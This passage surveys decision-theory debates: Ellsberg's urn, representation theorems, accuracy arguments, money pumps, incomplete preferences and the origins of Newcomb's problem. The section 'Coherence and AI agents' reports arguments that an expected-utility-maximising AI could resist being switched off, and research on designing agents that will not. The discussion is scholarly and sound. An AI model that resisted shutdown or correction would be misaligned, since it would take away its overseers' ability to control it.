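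Gilboa and Schmeidler did argue for the stronger conclusion, but they needed more than the theorem to do it. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue that someone without relevant information can only choose her probabilities arbitrarily, and that it is more rational for her to admit she lacks the information than to pretend she has it. Savage, for example, had trouble assigning a probability to total war. He could have written down 0.2, but he would have had no better reason for it than for 0.1, and a large decision might have depended on which he wrote.

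Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2012), in *Rationality of belief*, add that satisfying Savage's axioms is not enough for rational belief either. They imagine a student who is certain that he is a supremely gifted economist. When he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognise the depth of his ideas. He may satisfy all the axioms and revise his beliefs correctly, but he is deluded. The example is convincing, but it supports adding requirements to Savage's, so a defender of the axioms could accept it.

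The argument from missing information is more damaging to Savage's theory, but it does not establish the worst-case rule. Someone who refuses to pick one distribution could still be hopeful, compare the highest values in the table, and so bet on black. Ellsberg considered such people just as reasonable as the cautious majority.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept odd behaviour, such as avoiding information or letting irrelevant past costs affect a decision. The urn can illustrate both. Suppose the person in the last table will learn whether the ball is yellow before she chooses between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". If it is yellow, she wins either way. If not, she must choose between red and black. When she revises each distribution in her set, the chance of red is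 at least 1/3 and the chance of black could be 0, so she chooses red. She therefore expects to end up with "red or yellow", which she now values at 33.3. Without the information, she would take "black or yellow", which she values at 66.7, so she would pay not to be told.

She could avoid this by resolving to choose black even if she learns that the ball is not yellow. But if there had never been a prize on yellow, she would choose red after learning the same thing. Her decision would then depend on a prize that she can no longer win, much as someone sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Her defenders can say that she is keeping to a sensible plan, but they then have to explain why an agent who reconsiders after learning something should be bound by the plan.

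Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a good habit applied in the wrong place. In real life, someone who offers a bet on unknown odds may have set them in their own favor, so people learn to be wary. This is plausible, but it would not explain why Marschak and Savage kept their answers after thinking about them, unless the habit survives careful reflection. It also does not help Savage decide what probability to give to total war.

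The exchange moved some participants closer together. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that the existing theories do not explain Ellsberg's choices as rational responses to ambiguity. He proposes that a rational person should seek choices that hold up well across the distributions she takes seriously, and he accepts that what counts as such a choice depends on the options available. In their *Rejoinder* (2009) to commentators, Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Truman Bewley with exposing important weaknesses. They concede that the standard approach does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable, which is the problem that had troubled Schmeidler, but they do not accept his solution.

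### Other ways to represent the same preferences

Philosophers meanwhile began to doubt that a representation theorem could justify expected utility, even for someone who accepts every axiom. The theorem does not establish whether she really has the degrees of belief it assigns to her. In *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000), Zynda pointed out that a rival description always fits her preferences equally well.

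The walker with the umbrella had probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather, and expected utilities of 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. Zynda's alternative is to multiply each probability by nine and add one, which makes her degrees of belief 6.4 and 4.6. These add up to 11, but certainty is 10 on this scale, so they break the laws of probability. To score an option, she now multiplies each utility by her degree of belief, adds the products, and subtracts the sum of the utilities. Taking the umbrella scores 5 × 6.4 + 5 × 4.6 − 10 = 45, and leaving it scores 0 × 6.4 + 10 × 4.6 − 10 = 36. Each score is nine times the original expected utility, so she makes the same choices.

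Zynda's example only changes the scale, as when someone converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but other rivals differ in more than scale. Suppose the walker considers rain and dry weather equally likely but cares more about what happens to her in the rain. If her utilities are 1.2 times as large in rain and 0.8 times as large in dry weather, taking the umbrella is still worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, and leaving it is still worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. Savage could derive a unique set of probabilities only because he assumed that an outcome has the same utility in every state, and we cannot tell from her choices whether that is true of her.

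Alan Hájek illustrated the difficulty in *Arguments for—or against—Probabilism?* (2008). He imagined a theory on which a person prefers one option to another when more of the voodoo spirits inside her favour it. Anyone with transitive preferences can be represented this way, but nobody concludes that she contains spirits. He also observed that a critic could use Zynda's representation to argue in the same way that a rational person's beliefs break the laws of probability.

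Some defenders answer that a person's beliefs and desires are whatever the best representation of her preferences assigns to her. Chris Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg rejected this in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011). One problem is that it makes expected utility much less useful as advice. If her utilities are by definition the numbers that fit her choices, telling her to maximise expected utility only tells her to have preferences that satisfy the axioms. If her beliefs and desires are instead facts about her that she can know independently, the theorem does not show that she should combine them by the expected utility rule to form her preferences.

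David Christensen had suggested in 2001 that a further principle could close the gap, namely that a rational person should prefer to stake a prize on the event she is more confident will happen. This principle ties her actual confidence to her preferences, and it is very plausible when the prize would be worth the same to her in either event. But it is a claim about how a rational person's beliefs should guide her choices, so the defender has added a norm of the kind the theorem was supposed to justify.

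Most of these critics still accepted expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg wanted firmer foundations for decision theory, and Kenny Easwaran tried to provide some in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014). He took probabilities and utilities as given, started from dominance, and added conditions under which an agent should be indifferent between two acts. One such condition would require her to accept a loss of utility in one state for an equal gain in another, equally likely state. With enough of these exchanges, she can compare acts by their expected utility. A cautious agent of Buchak's kind would refuse some of the exchanges, so the dispute returns to whether a rational person must accept them.

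### Arguments from accuracy

James Joyce had already begun a different defence of probabilities in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), one that does not depend on preferences or bets. He assumed that degrees of belief should be close to the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. He then proved that, for a certain class of measures of inaccuracy, anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability could have had others that are closer to the truth whatever happens.

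Suppose a cautious person facing Ellsberg's urn believes "black" to degree 0 and "not black" to degree 1/3, the lowest chances she considers possible. A common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances between her beliefs and the truth.

| Degrees of belief in "black" and "not black" | Inaccuracy if the ball is black | Inaccuracy if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1/3 | 1.11 | 0.44 |
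| 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

The second pair is more accurate whichever ball comes out, so her beliefs are dominated. This is a better argument about belief than the representation theorem, because it gives her a reason to avoid such beliefs that does not depend on how anyone interprets her choices.

However, the result depends on the measure. Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that Joyce had excluded a natural measure, which adds the distances without squaring them. On that measure, both pairs score 1.33 if the ball is black and 0.67 if it is not, and no probabilities do better than her original beliefs. Joyce's defenders therefore have to justify squaring, or at least explain why adding plain distances is wrong.

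Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent can also deny that the argument applies to her. She considers a range of probabilities possible, each of which obeys the laws, and uses the lowest when she decides how to bet, but she does not believe "black" to degree 0. Joyce's argument concerns only what to believe, so Buchak's agent, who has ordinary probabilities, can accept all of it and still refuse to maximise expected utility.

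## Money pumps and the charge of exploitability

Money pumps are meant to do for preferences what Joyce's argument does for beliefs, by showing that an agent is willing to make trades that will leave her worse off by her own standards whatever happens. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the classic example in 1955 to argue against preferences that run in a circle. Later writers built pumps against people who violate the other axioms of expected utility.

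### The dean and the three contracts

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson retells the 1955 story in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A dean has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because a higher rank matters more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

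She starts with A. The dean hints that $20 would get her C, and she pays. He then swaps C for B and B for A, charging her $20 each time. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

Cyclic preferences can come from a sensible rule. George Schumm imagined a buyer choosing between boxes of Christmas ornaments. There are three boxes, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. Any two boxes differ noticeably in only one colour, and the buyer picks the box whose ball of that colour she likes better. This rule can lead her to prefer the second box to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

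Economists also use money pumps to measure how inconsistent a shopper is. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a shopper pays 11 for one basket when another would have cost her 8. At different prices, she pays 9 for the second basket when the first would have cost 7. A trader could buy each basket at the lower price and sell it to her at the higher one, making 4 on the first and 1 on the second, for a total of 5, or a quarter of the 20 she spends. Such a measure doesn't show whether she ought to be consistent.

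### Seeing the pump coming

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out that the candidate can stop the pump if she sees what the dean is doing, since she "need not act as if [she] wore blinders". If the pump works only because the dean knows more than she does, her loss shows that she lacked information, and fully rational people lose money that way too.

To check Schick's point, suppose she knows all three offers in advance and uses backward induction, working backwards from the last offer. At the third offer she would swap B for A, since she prefers A even after paying. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her $60 poorer with A, while refusing it would leave her $20 poorer with C. She prefers the second outcome, so she would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between paying $20 for C and keeping A and paying nothing, and she takes C. The pump stops after this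 one trade, which she is happy with.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a way to make the money pump work again. The dean still makes three offers, but if the candidate refuses one, he repeats it next time. Her final outcome now depends only on how many times she trades. The table shows the reasoning through the decision tree, starting from the end.

| Offer | Trades already made | If she accepts, she ends with | If she refuses, she ends with | Her choice |
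|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 2 | A, $60 poorer | B, $40 poorer | accept |
| Third | 1 | B, $40 poorer | C, $20 poorer | accept |
| Third | 0 | C, $20 poorer | A | accept |
| Second | 1 | A, $60 poorer | B, $40 poorer | accept |
| Second | 0 | B, $40 poorer | C, $20 poorer | accept |
| First | 0 | A, $60 poorer | B, $40 poorer | accept |

She accepts every offer and pays $60 for the contract she already had, although she foresaw every trade. Refusing an offer doesn't help her, because she knows she will trade at every later chance. Rabinowicz proved that the same thing happens with any number of offers, as long as the fees never outweigh her preferences.

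Rabinowicz had argued in a journal in 1995 that foresight stops the pump, so he had some reason not to see the mistake. He discovered the new version of the pump in the autumn of 1997, while thinking about a draft by the philosopher Howard Sobel, and described this in print. Few changes of mind in decision theory have such a clear record of the date and cause.

The new pump's weak point was its assumption that the candidate would still trust herself to choose rationally after an irrational choice. The second row from the bottom describes her after she has refused the first offer, and refusing it would have been irrational. If she then expects to go on making mistakes, the calculation for the first offer changes. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) described another series of choices that avoids this difficulty, and *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*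 (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presented a simpler one.

In the version in Gustafsson's book, accepting any offer ends the series. The dean first offers to leave the candidate alone with A for $20. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B, and if she refuses that, to swap A for C. She would accept the last offer and take C, so at the second she would take B, which she prefers to C. At the first offer, she is therefore choosing between A for $20 and B for nothing. She prefers A, so she pays $20 for something she could have kept for free. She can work this out without assuming that she would choose rationally after an irrational choice.

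### What the loss proves

Rabinowicz now accepted that a cyclic agent with foresight is exploitable, but he still denied that this makes her preferences irrational. He compared her to someone who distrusts her own future opinions. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that she will be brainwashed tonight and left only 50% confident of some claim tomorrow. She now thinks that, if this happens, the claim will still be 75% likely to be true. A bookmaker offers her two bets today. One costs 1 and pays 5 if she is brainwashed. The other costs 15 and pays 20 if the claim is true, with a refund if she is not brainwashed. Both bets are fair given her current probabilities.

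If there is no brainwashing, she loses 1 on the first bet. If there is, she wins 4 on the first bet but willingly sells back the second for 10, losing 5 on it. Either way she is 1 poorer. Refusing today's bets won't protect her if the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer regardless, since he can add a few cents to each bet to tempt her. Yet she is right to distrust an opinion that comes from brainwashing.

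The philosophers Magnus Jiborn and Edward McClennen pointed out to Rabinowicz that the comparison is imperfect. The distrustful person expects her judgement to get worse, while the candidate expects her preferences to stay the same, so the candidate can't blame her loss on a future defect. Rabinowicz answered with the example of a married couple who share their property. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B. A trader can charge the wife to swap A for B, the husband to swap B for C, and the wife to swap C for A. The couple loses money although neither spouse has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz thinks a person at different times can be like this couple, and that keeping one's choices in harmony over time is desirable but not rationally required.

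That may excuse a person whose preferences change, but it is less convincing for the candidate, because she holds all of her cyclic preferences at every moment. Gustafsson says that the pump is evidence against having such preferences, and that paying the $20 may be quite sensible given that she has them. He also has to assume that preferences are irrational if they could force someone to pay for what she could have kept for free, even if nobody ever tries to exploit them. Rabinowicz would reply that preferences with bad effects can still have good grounds, as the ornament buyer's do.

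Some critics object that money pumps prove too much, because even an agent who simply prefers more money to less seems open to one. In their example, each offer in an endless series adds a dollar to what she holds, but if she accepts them all she must give everything back and pay a fee. She seems bound to accept each one. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight would not accept them all. Wherever she stops she could have had more, but missing a gain is different from paying for something she could have kept.

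### Independence and the price of protection

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld applied the same style of argument to independence. Hammond proved that anyone who considers only the possible consequences when planning, and who at each later point chooses as if the decision began there, must satisfy the independence axiom. Seidenfeld argued that giving up independence makes a person's plans conflict with her later choices, but that giving up completeness need not.

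The cautious rank-dependent agent from the discussion of Savage's letter shows how the conflict arises. She prefers the small prize to a spin of the wheel, but if a coin toss will give her the large prize on tails, she would rather have the wheel than the small prize on heads.

Suppose she holds a ticket for the large prize on tails and the wheel on heads. A trader tells her that if the coin lands heads, he will offer her the small prize in place of the wheel. She knows that she would accept, so her ticket is now worth 6.75 to her instead of 7.29. The trader then offers to go away for a fee that costs her 0.3 units of utility whatever happens. Paying leaves her with 6.99, so she pays to avoid an offer that she could have declined for free.

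Gustafsson also has a money pump for Savage's original answers to Allais. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone gets Gamble 2 or Gamble 3, and after the toss she would pay $100 to swap Gamble 2 for Gamble 1, or Gamble 3 for Gamble 4. Before the toss, she has a 5% chance of $2,500,000, a 50% chance of $500,000 and a 45% chance of nothing. The swaps would leave those chances unchanged and cost her $100 however the coin landed, so she would pay $50 in advance to avoid them. This resembles Raiffa's coin toss with a fee added. Gustafsson has a similar pump for people who give Ellsberg's answers.

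### Past risks and fixed plans

In 1989 Machina rejected a premise of these arguments, that after the coin lands heads, the cautious agent must choose as if nothing had come before. She has already run a risk, and her attitude to the remaining risks may depend on it. On this view the trader's offer doesn't tempt her, so she keeps the wheel and has no reason to pay him to go away.

Machina gave the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it but prefers tossing a coin to handing it over directly. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin objects that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. She replies that he has had his chance. Her reply is obviously reasonable, but it supports Machina's case less than it seems to, because giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to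 her as a favourite. Once the outcomes are described in terms that include fairness, the mother need not violate independence.

The cautious agent's choice is harder to defend. Someone with the same tastes who would have won nothing on tails plans to take the small prize on heads. So after the coin lands heads, the two have the same tastes and options but choose differently, and the cautious agent's choice depends on a prize she can no longer win. Gustafsson considers that prize a sunk cost. Machina has to explain why it is more like the mother's fair toss than like the price of a bad film.

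In 1990 McClennen proposed another way out, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent picks a plan that leads to the best of what she could end up with, and carries it out even if she would otherwise have been tempted to depart from it. The cautious agent can therefore plan to keep the wheel, and then keep it. McClennen thought adopting a plan could change what a person wants when the time comes.

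Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of this idea and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments. If the agent follows her plan while preferring, all things considered, to abandon it, she chooses against her own preference. If the plan changes her preferences, she has had to give up her original ones to avoid a loss, so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If she cares about sticking to the plan for its own sake, she needs a reason to care once the circumstances that made it worth adopting have passed. This last objection seems too quick, since many people value keeping their resolutions, but it is hard to argue that rationality requires them to.

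Rabinowicz took a middle position. In his view, a person should consider only the plans she expects to carry out. Self-control therefore gives her more plans to choose from, but she is not irrational if she lacks it.

Resolute choice works better for the cautious agent than for the dean's candidate, because the cautious agent has a clear favourite among her plans. The candidate has to choose between A, B and C all at once, and whichever she picks, she prefers another. Unless she has a further rule for choosing among all three, she has no best plan to stick to.

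### Options that an agent cannot rank

Someone may also lack a preference between two options. Suppose a woman has job offers in Cardiff and Bangkok and can't rank them. She isn't indifferent, because if she were, a slightly lower salary in Cardiff would make her prefer Bangkok, and it doesn't. She might swap Cardiff for Bangkok, and then swap Bangkok for Cardiff at $100 a year less. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but she ends up with a worse version of the job she started with.

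Nothing compels her to make those trades, so this pump is weaker than the dean's. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley described a policy that protects her, which is never to choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up Cardiff at full pay, she refuses Cardiff at $100 less and keeps Bangkok. If her preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming, the policy never requires her to act against a preference. The AI researcher John Wentworth had suggested that such an agent trade only for something she definitely prefers to what she has. That also prevents the loss, but she would then turn down Bangkok even when she could swap it for Cardiff at a higher salary.

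Gustafsson has a pump that seems to compel her. He gives her four decisions in order, and any acceptance ends the series.

1. Keep Cardiff at $100 less.
2. Keep Cardiff at $200 less.
3. Take Bangkok at full pay.
4. Choose between Cardiff at full pay and Bangkok at $100 less.

At the last step she might choose either job. At the third, she takes Bangkok at full pay, because that avoids the risk of ending up there at $100 less and gives up nothing she prefers. At the second, she might accept Cardiff at $200 less or go on to Bangkok. So refusing at the first step might leave her with Cardiff at $200 less, and can't lead to anything she prefers to Cardiff at $100 less. She therefore accepts Cardiff at $100 less, and loses $100 a year for nothing.

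Thornley's policy also blocks this pump. If she refuses Bangkok at full pay, she will not take it later at $100 less, so she can safely refuse every offer and keep Cardiff. Gustafsson objects that the better Bangkok offer is gone by the last step, and he sees nothing irrational in taking the worse one then. He may be right, but the policy only has to be reasonable to follow. If a person can keep the gaps in her preferences and reliably avoid loss without ever choosing an option she disprefers, the charge that she is exploitable is weak.

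Sami Petersen developed a general version of such a policy in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His agent picks any acceptable plan that no other plan has beaten at an earlier point. He proved that the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had, even when it is uncertain what will happen. Petersen also argues that the policy doesn't gradually force the agent to rank everything. He gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still has no preference between the two. For an agent that meets options it had never thought of, he proved a limit on how many gaps in its preferences its choices can appear to close.

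The gap in this argument matters for the other axioms because Gustafsson assumes completeness when he defends transitivity and the standard form of independence. His money pump against strict circles does not assume completeness. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, but prefers three to one. Her preferences violate transitivity without forming a strict circle. Gustafsson gets a strict circle by offering her lottery tickets whose prizes depend on the roll of a die.

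| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Ticket 2 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| Ticket 3 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

Ticket 1 is as good as Ticket 2 on the first four numbers and better on the last two, so she prefers Ticket 1 by dominance. In the same way she prefers Ticket 2 to Ticket 3 and Ticket 3 to Ticket 1, and the dean's scheme will work on her. But each ticket gives her an equal chance of one, two or three lumps. If she cares only about those chances, she is indifferent between the tickets, and she will reject the dominance principle rather than pay anybody.

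Gustafsson admits that his argument for continuity, the last axiom, is only close to a money pump. Continuity rules out someone who prefers two candy bars to one but won't accept any chance of sudden death, however small, to get the second. She will pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, no matter how close to zero the risk is. Gustafsson finds that nearly as bad as paying for nothing. But her money does buy a lower risk of death, which is what she cares about most.

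### Coherence and AI agents

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI have used money-pump arguments to predict how it will behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent that never throws away what it values will look as if it maximises expected utility. Such an agent might resist being switched off, because it can't increase its expected utility while it is off. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this conclusion does not follow, because an observer can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function over whole histories of the world. Predicting that an AI will pursue goals dangerously requires a separate argument that it will have the kind of goals that lead to such behaviour.

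Thornley made a different objection. Writers on AI safety often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that anyone who does not maximise expected utility risks a needless loss. He checked the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's are not about losses, and a theorem from statistics that is about dominated choices assumes completeness at the start. Shah answered with a short proof that if an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds and nobody can pump it, its preferences are transitive. But as Shah acknowledged, an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. He agreed that there are no coherence theorems on Thornley's definition, though he found the definition odd.

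The philosopher Adam Bales also concluded that the simple argument from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails. He had already argued, with Cohen and Handfield in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, for taking people's incomplete preferences seriously. They observe that such preferences are everywhere in ordinary life, and that a theory that calls them irrational has no advice for the people who have them.

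Predicting what an AI will do requires different premises from judging what is rational. Gustafsson has to show that rationality does not allow past options to affect a choice, whereas someone forecasting an AI's behaviour has to show that past options will not in fact affect it, and a developer might train a system so that they do. Thornley hopes to use gaps in this way to design an agent that will not give anything up to stop people from switching it off. Wentworth and David Lorell objected that the gaps would lead the agent into dominated choices, and Petersen wrote his proofs in reply.

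The dispute has since moved towards how to design AI systems and how to measure human preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out six assumptions behind Thornley's argument that many agents will favour preventing their own shutdown. One is that the agent chooses by backward induction, which a resolute agent does not do. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, because the people surveyed must always prefer one of two answers and can't say that the two are incomparable.

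That criticism also bears on attempts to measure the preferences of AI systems. *Utility Engineering* (2025) defines coherent preferences as complete and transitive ones and looks for them in language models. A test that always makes the model pick one of two outcomes can't easily distinguish a preference from an arbitrary choice between outcomes the model does not rank. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that several models were coherent about the economic content of their choices, but irrelevant features of the menu could still sway them. A trader who controlled the menu might be able to exploit that, whatever the models' preferences about money.

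### Who gave up a view

Rabinowicz is the clearest case of an expert persuaded by a money pump, and the claim he gave up was about money pumps. He doubted that exploitability proves irrationality as much in 2000 as he had in 1995.

A similar change may have happened in the debate about bets over time. Isaac Levi in 1988 and Patrick Maher in 1992 argued that someone who sees a sure loss coming can refuse the early bets. Brian Skyrms replied in 1993 that this does not help if the bookmaker will come back anyway, and added that he believed the three of them were now "in substantial agreement". His report is weaker evidence than a statement by Levi or Maher would be. Shah's concession to Thornley was narrower still, since he had doubts about completeness before Thornley wrote. On LessWrong, the forum where much of the AI dispute took place, the *Coherence Arguments* page shows the same score,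 158, for Yudkowsky's essay and Thornley's rebuttal, although readers there also vote for posts they disagree with.

The critics of the axioms mostly responded by rejecting a premise. Machina kept his theories without independence and denied that the past is irrelevant. McClennen accepted that people who reason backwards are open to exploitation, and took this as a reason to be resolute. Seidenfeld thought the conflict between choices at different times was a good reason to keep independence, but he was willing to give up completeness. None of them has reported giving up a disputed pattern of preferences because it would cost the person who has it money.

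The philosopher Larry Temkin goes further than most critics of transitivity. He argues that "better than" itself may be circular, because the considerations that matter when comparing two outcomes can differ from those that matter when comparing either with a third. He knows about money pumps and still holds this view. To change his mind, an opponent would have to show that a judgement about which outcome is better must be false if acting on it, one trade at a time, would lose money. The dean's scheme does not show that, and Broome, who thinks Temkin is wrong, argues from the meaning of "better" instead.

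## Newcomb's problem and the rise of causal decision theory, 1969–1981

The critics of transitivity, completeness and independence objected to conditions on preferences, but Newcomb's problem divides people who agree that a rational agent maximises expected utility. They disagree about which probabilities she should use. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented the problem in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin Kruskal. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Kruskal told him about it at a cocktail party that Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick published the problem in 1969.

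### The two boxes

A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices puts two boxes in front of you. The clear box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The being has already predicted your choice. If it predicted that you would one-box, it put the million in the opaque box. If it predicted that you would two-box or choose at random, such as by tossing a coin, it left the opaque box empty. You know all of this when you choose.

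| | The million is in the box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

You have a reason to one-box because the being has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will almost certainly get the million if you one-box and only $1,000 if you two-box. But you also have a reason to two-box, because the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

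Nozick wrote that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly over what it was. Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box. His colleague Benford (2010) reports that Newcomb saw no reason to fight a godlike being.

### Two formulas

The rule that favours one-boxing is evidential decision theory (EDT), which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had set out in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. It weights each outcome by the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. If the states are S₁, S₂ and so on, the value of an act A is

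V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × u(A, S₂) + …

where P(S₁ | A) is the probability of S₁ given A, and u(A, S₁) is the utility of doing A in S₁. Suppose that the being is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that utility equals dollars. Then

V(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

One-boxing has the higher value even if the being is much less accurate than this, as long as it is right more than 50.05% of the time.

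Causal decision theory (CDT) uses states that the act cannot influence, and gives each state the same probability whichever act the agent is considering:

U(A) = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A, S₂) + …

If q is your probability that the million is in the box, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q. Two-boxing is worth 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which equals 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

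The causal formula works only with the right states. Nozick also described the problem with a different pair:

| | The prediction is correct | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in this table, and the states are probabilistically independent of the act, since the being is right 99% of the time either way. Putting 0.99 and 0.01 into the causal formula would therefore give 990,000 and 11,000, as in EDT. A causal theorist has to reject the table because the act causally influences these states. Once the being has made its prediction, your choice determines whether the prediction was correct.

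Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer for either table, so its users don't have to ask what influences what. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* counts this as an advantage, on the grounds that probabilistic independence is much better understood than causal independence.

### What the dominance principle left out

The example of the student who decided not to study had already shown that dominance reasoning needs some restriction, but decision theorists had not settled which one. Nozick pointed out that Savage had put no such restriction on his postulates. The obvious remedy was to use dominance only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise to use expected utility with Jeffrey's conditional probabilities. This rule correctly recommends studying, and it also recommends one-boxing. Nozick had suggested it, with some reservations,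 in his 1963 doctoral dissertation.

By 1969 Nozick had rejected the proposed remedy because of an example about a man who doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of a painful inherited disease and carried a gene for it that also produces a tendency towards scholarship. The other had neither. The son is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the gene. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that he will die young, so the remedy tells him to play baseball, even though his choice can't change who his father is. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild" in a 1974 reply to readers in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

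| Case | State | Is the act evidence about the state? | Does the act influence the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | the weather | no | no |
| Exam | whether she passes | yes | yes |
| Inherited disease | who his father is | yes | no |
| Newcomb's problem | what is in the box | yes | no |

Nozick concluded that dominance reasoning fails only when the act influences the state. On his view, it fails for the exam but holds for the inherited disease and for Newcomb's problem.

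He did not think the comparison with the disease proved that people should two-box. Whatever makes one case hard and another easy might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who argues from a parallel case has to explain why the hard case seems harder. He required the same of one-boxers. One reader had written that Newcomb's problem was equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and openly, but had not explained why people who would one-box in that game disagree about Newcomb's problem.

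In another argument for two-boxing, a friend can see inside the opaque box. She will want you to take both boxes whether or not the million is there, so you know her advice before she gives it. Someone who follows EDT would take both boxes after seeing inside, but would expect the being to have foreseen that. They would therefore pay to keep the contents hidden, much as the cautious person facing Ellsberg's urn would pay not to learn whether the ball was yellow. An evidentialist can reply that people should act on the evidence they have, not on what a better-informed friend would say, but that reply is less convincing when you already know the friend's advice.

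Some people tried to avoid the conflict by supposing that the choice influences the past. Newcomb objected with a variant in which the being puts a number in the opaque box and pays the million only if the number is prime. A choice made today cannot make a number prime. Nozick answered that the choice would only have to affect which number the being wrote down. If choices could affect the past in this way, CDT would recommend one-boxing too, so causal theorists assume that they can't.

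### From a letter to a theory

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed a causal formula in a letter he sent to David Lewis on 21 May 1972, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). The formula replaces P(S | A) in Jeffrey's formula with the probability that S would be the case if the agent were to do A. Your choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box, so this probability is q for both acts, and the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher.

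Stalnaker wrote that he had just discovered Nozick's puzzle and that his intuition had been to take both boxes. That seemed to conflict with maximising expected utility, and his formula removed the conflict. He granted that an act can be evidence of something good that it doesn't cause, but wrote that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform it. The evidence still matters for belief, so after taking both boxes you should bet that the million isn't there, but you have no reason to wish you had chosen differently.

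*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1976) brought the idea to a wider audience. It first circulated as a discussion paper and came out in a book in 1978. Gibbard and Harper wrote that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it.

That question can have two answers. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow describes someone who two-boxed against a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. It seems true that if she had one-boxed, the predictor would have predicted it and she would be a millionaire. It also seems true that if she had one-boxed, the box would still have been empty and she would have nothing. Causal theorists need the second reading, which holds fixed everything the choice does not influence. A one-boxer can fairly object that the formula doesn't support this choice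 of reading.

Stalnaker's formula also had a technical problem. Suppose a bet on a coin toss costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If you took the bet, you would lose either $99 or $100. But if you turn it down and nobody tosses the coin, there may be no fact about which amount you would have lost. If so, "if you had taken the bet, you would have lost $99" is false, and so is the same statement about $100. Each then has probability zero, so the formula values this terrible bet at zero.

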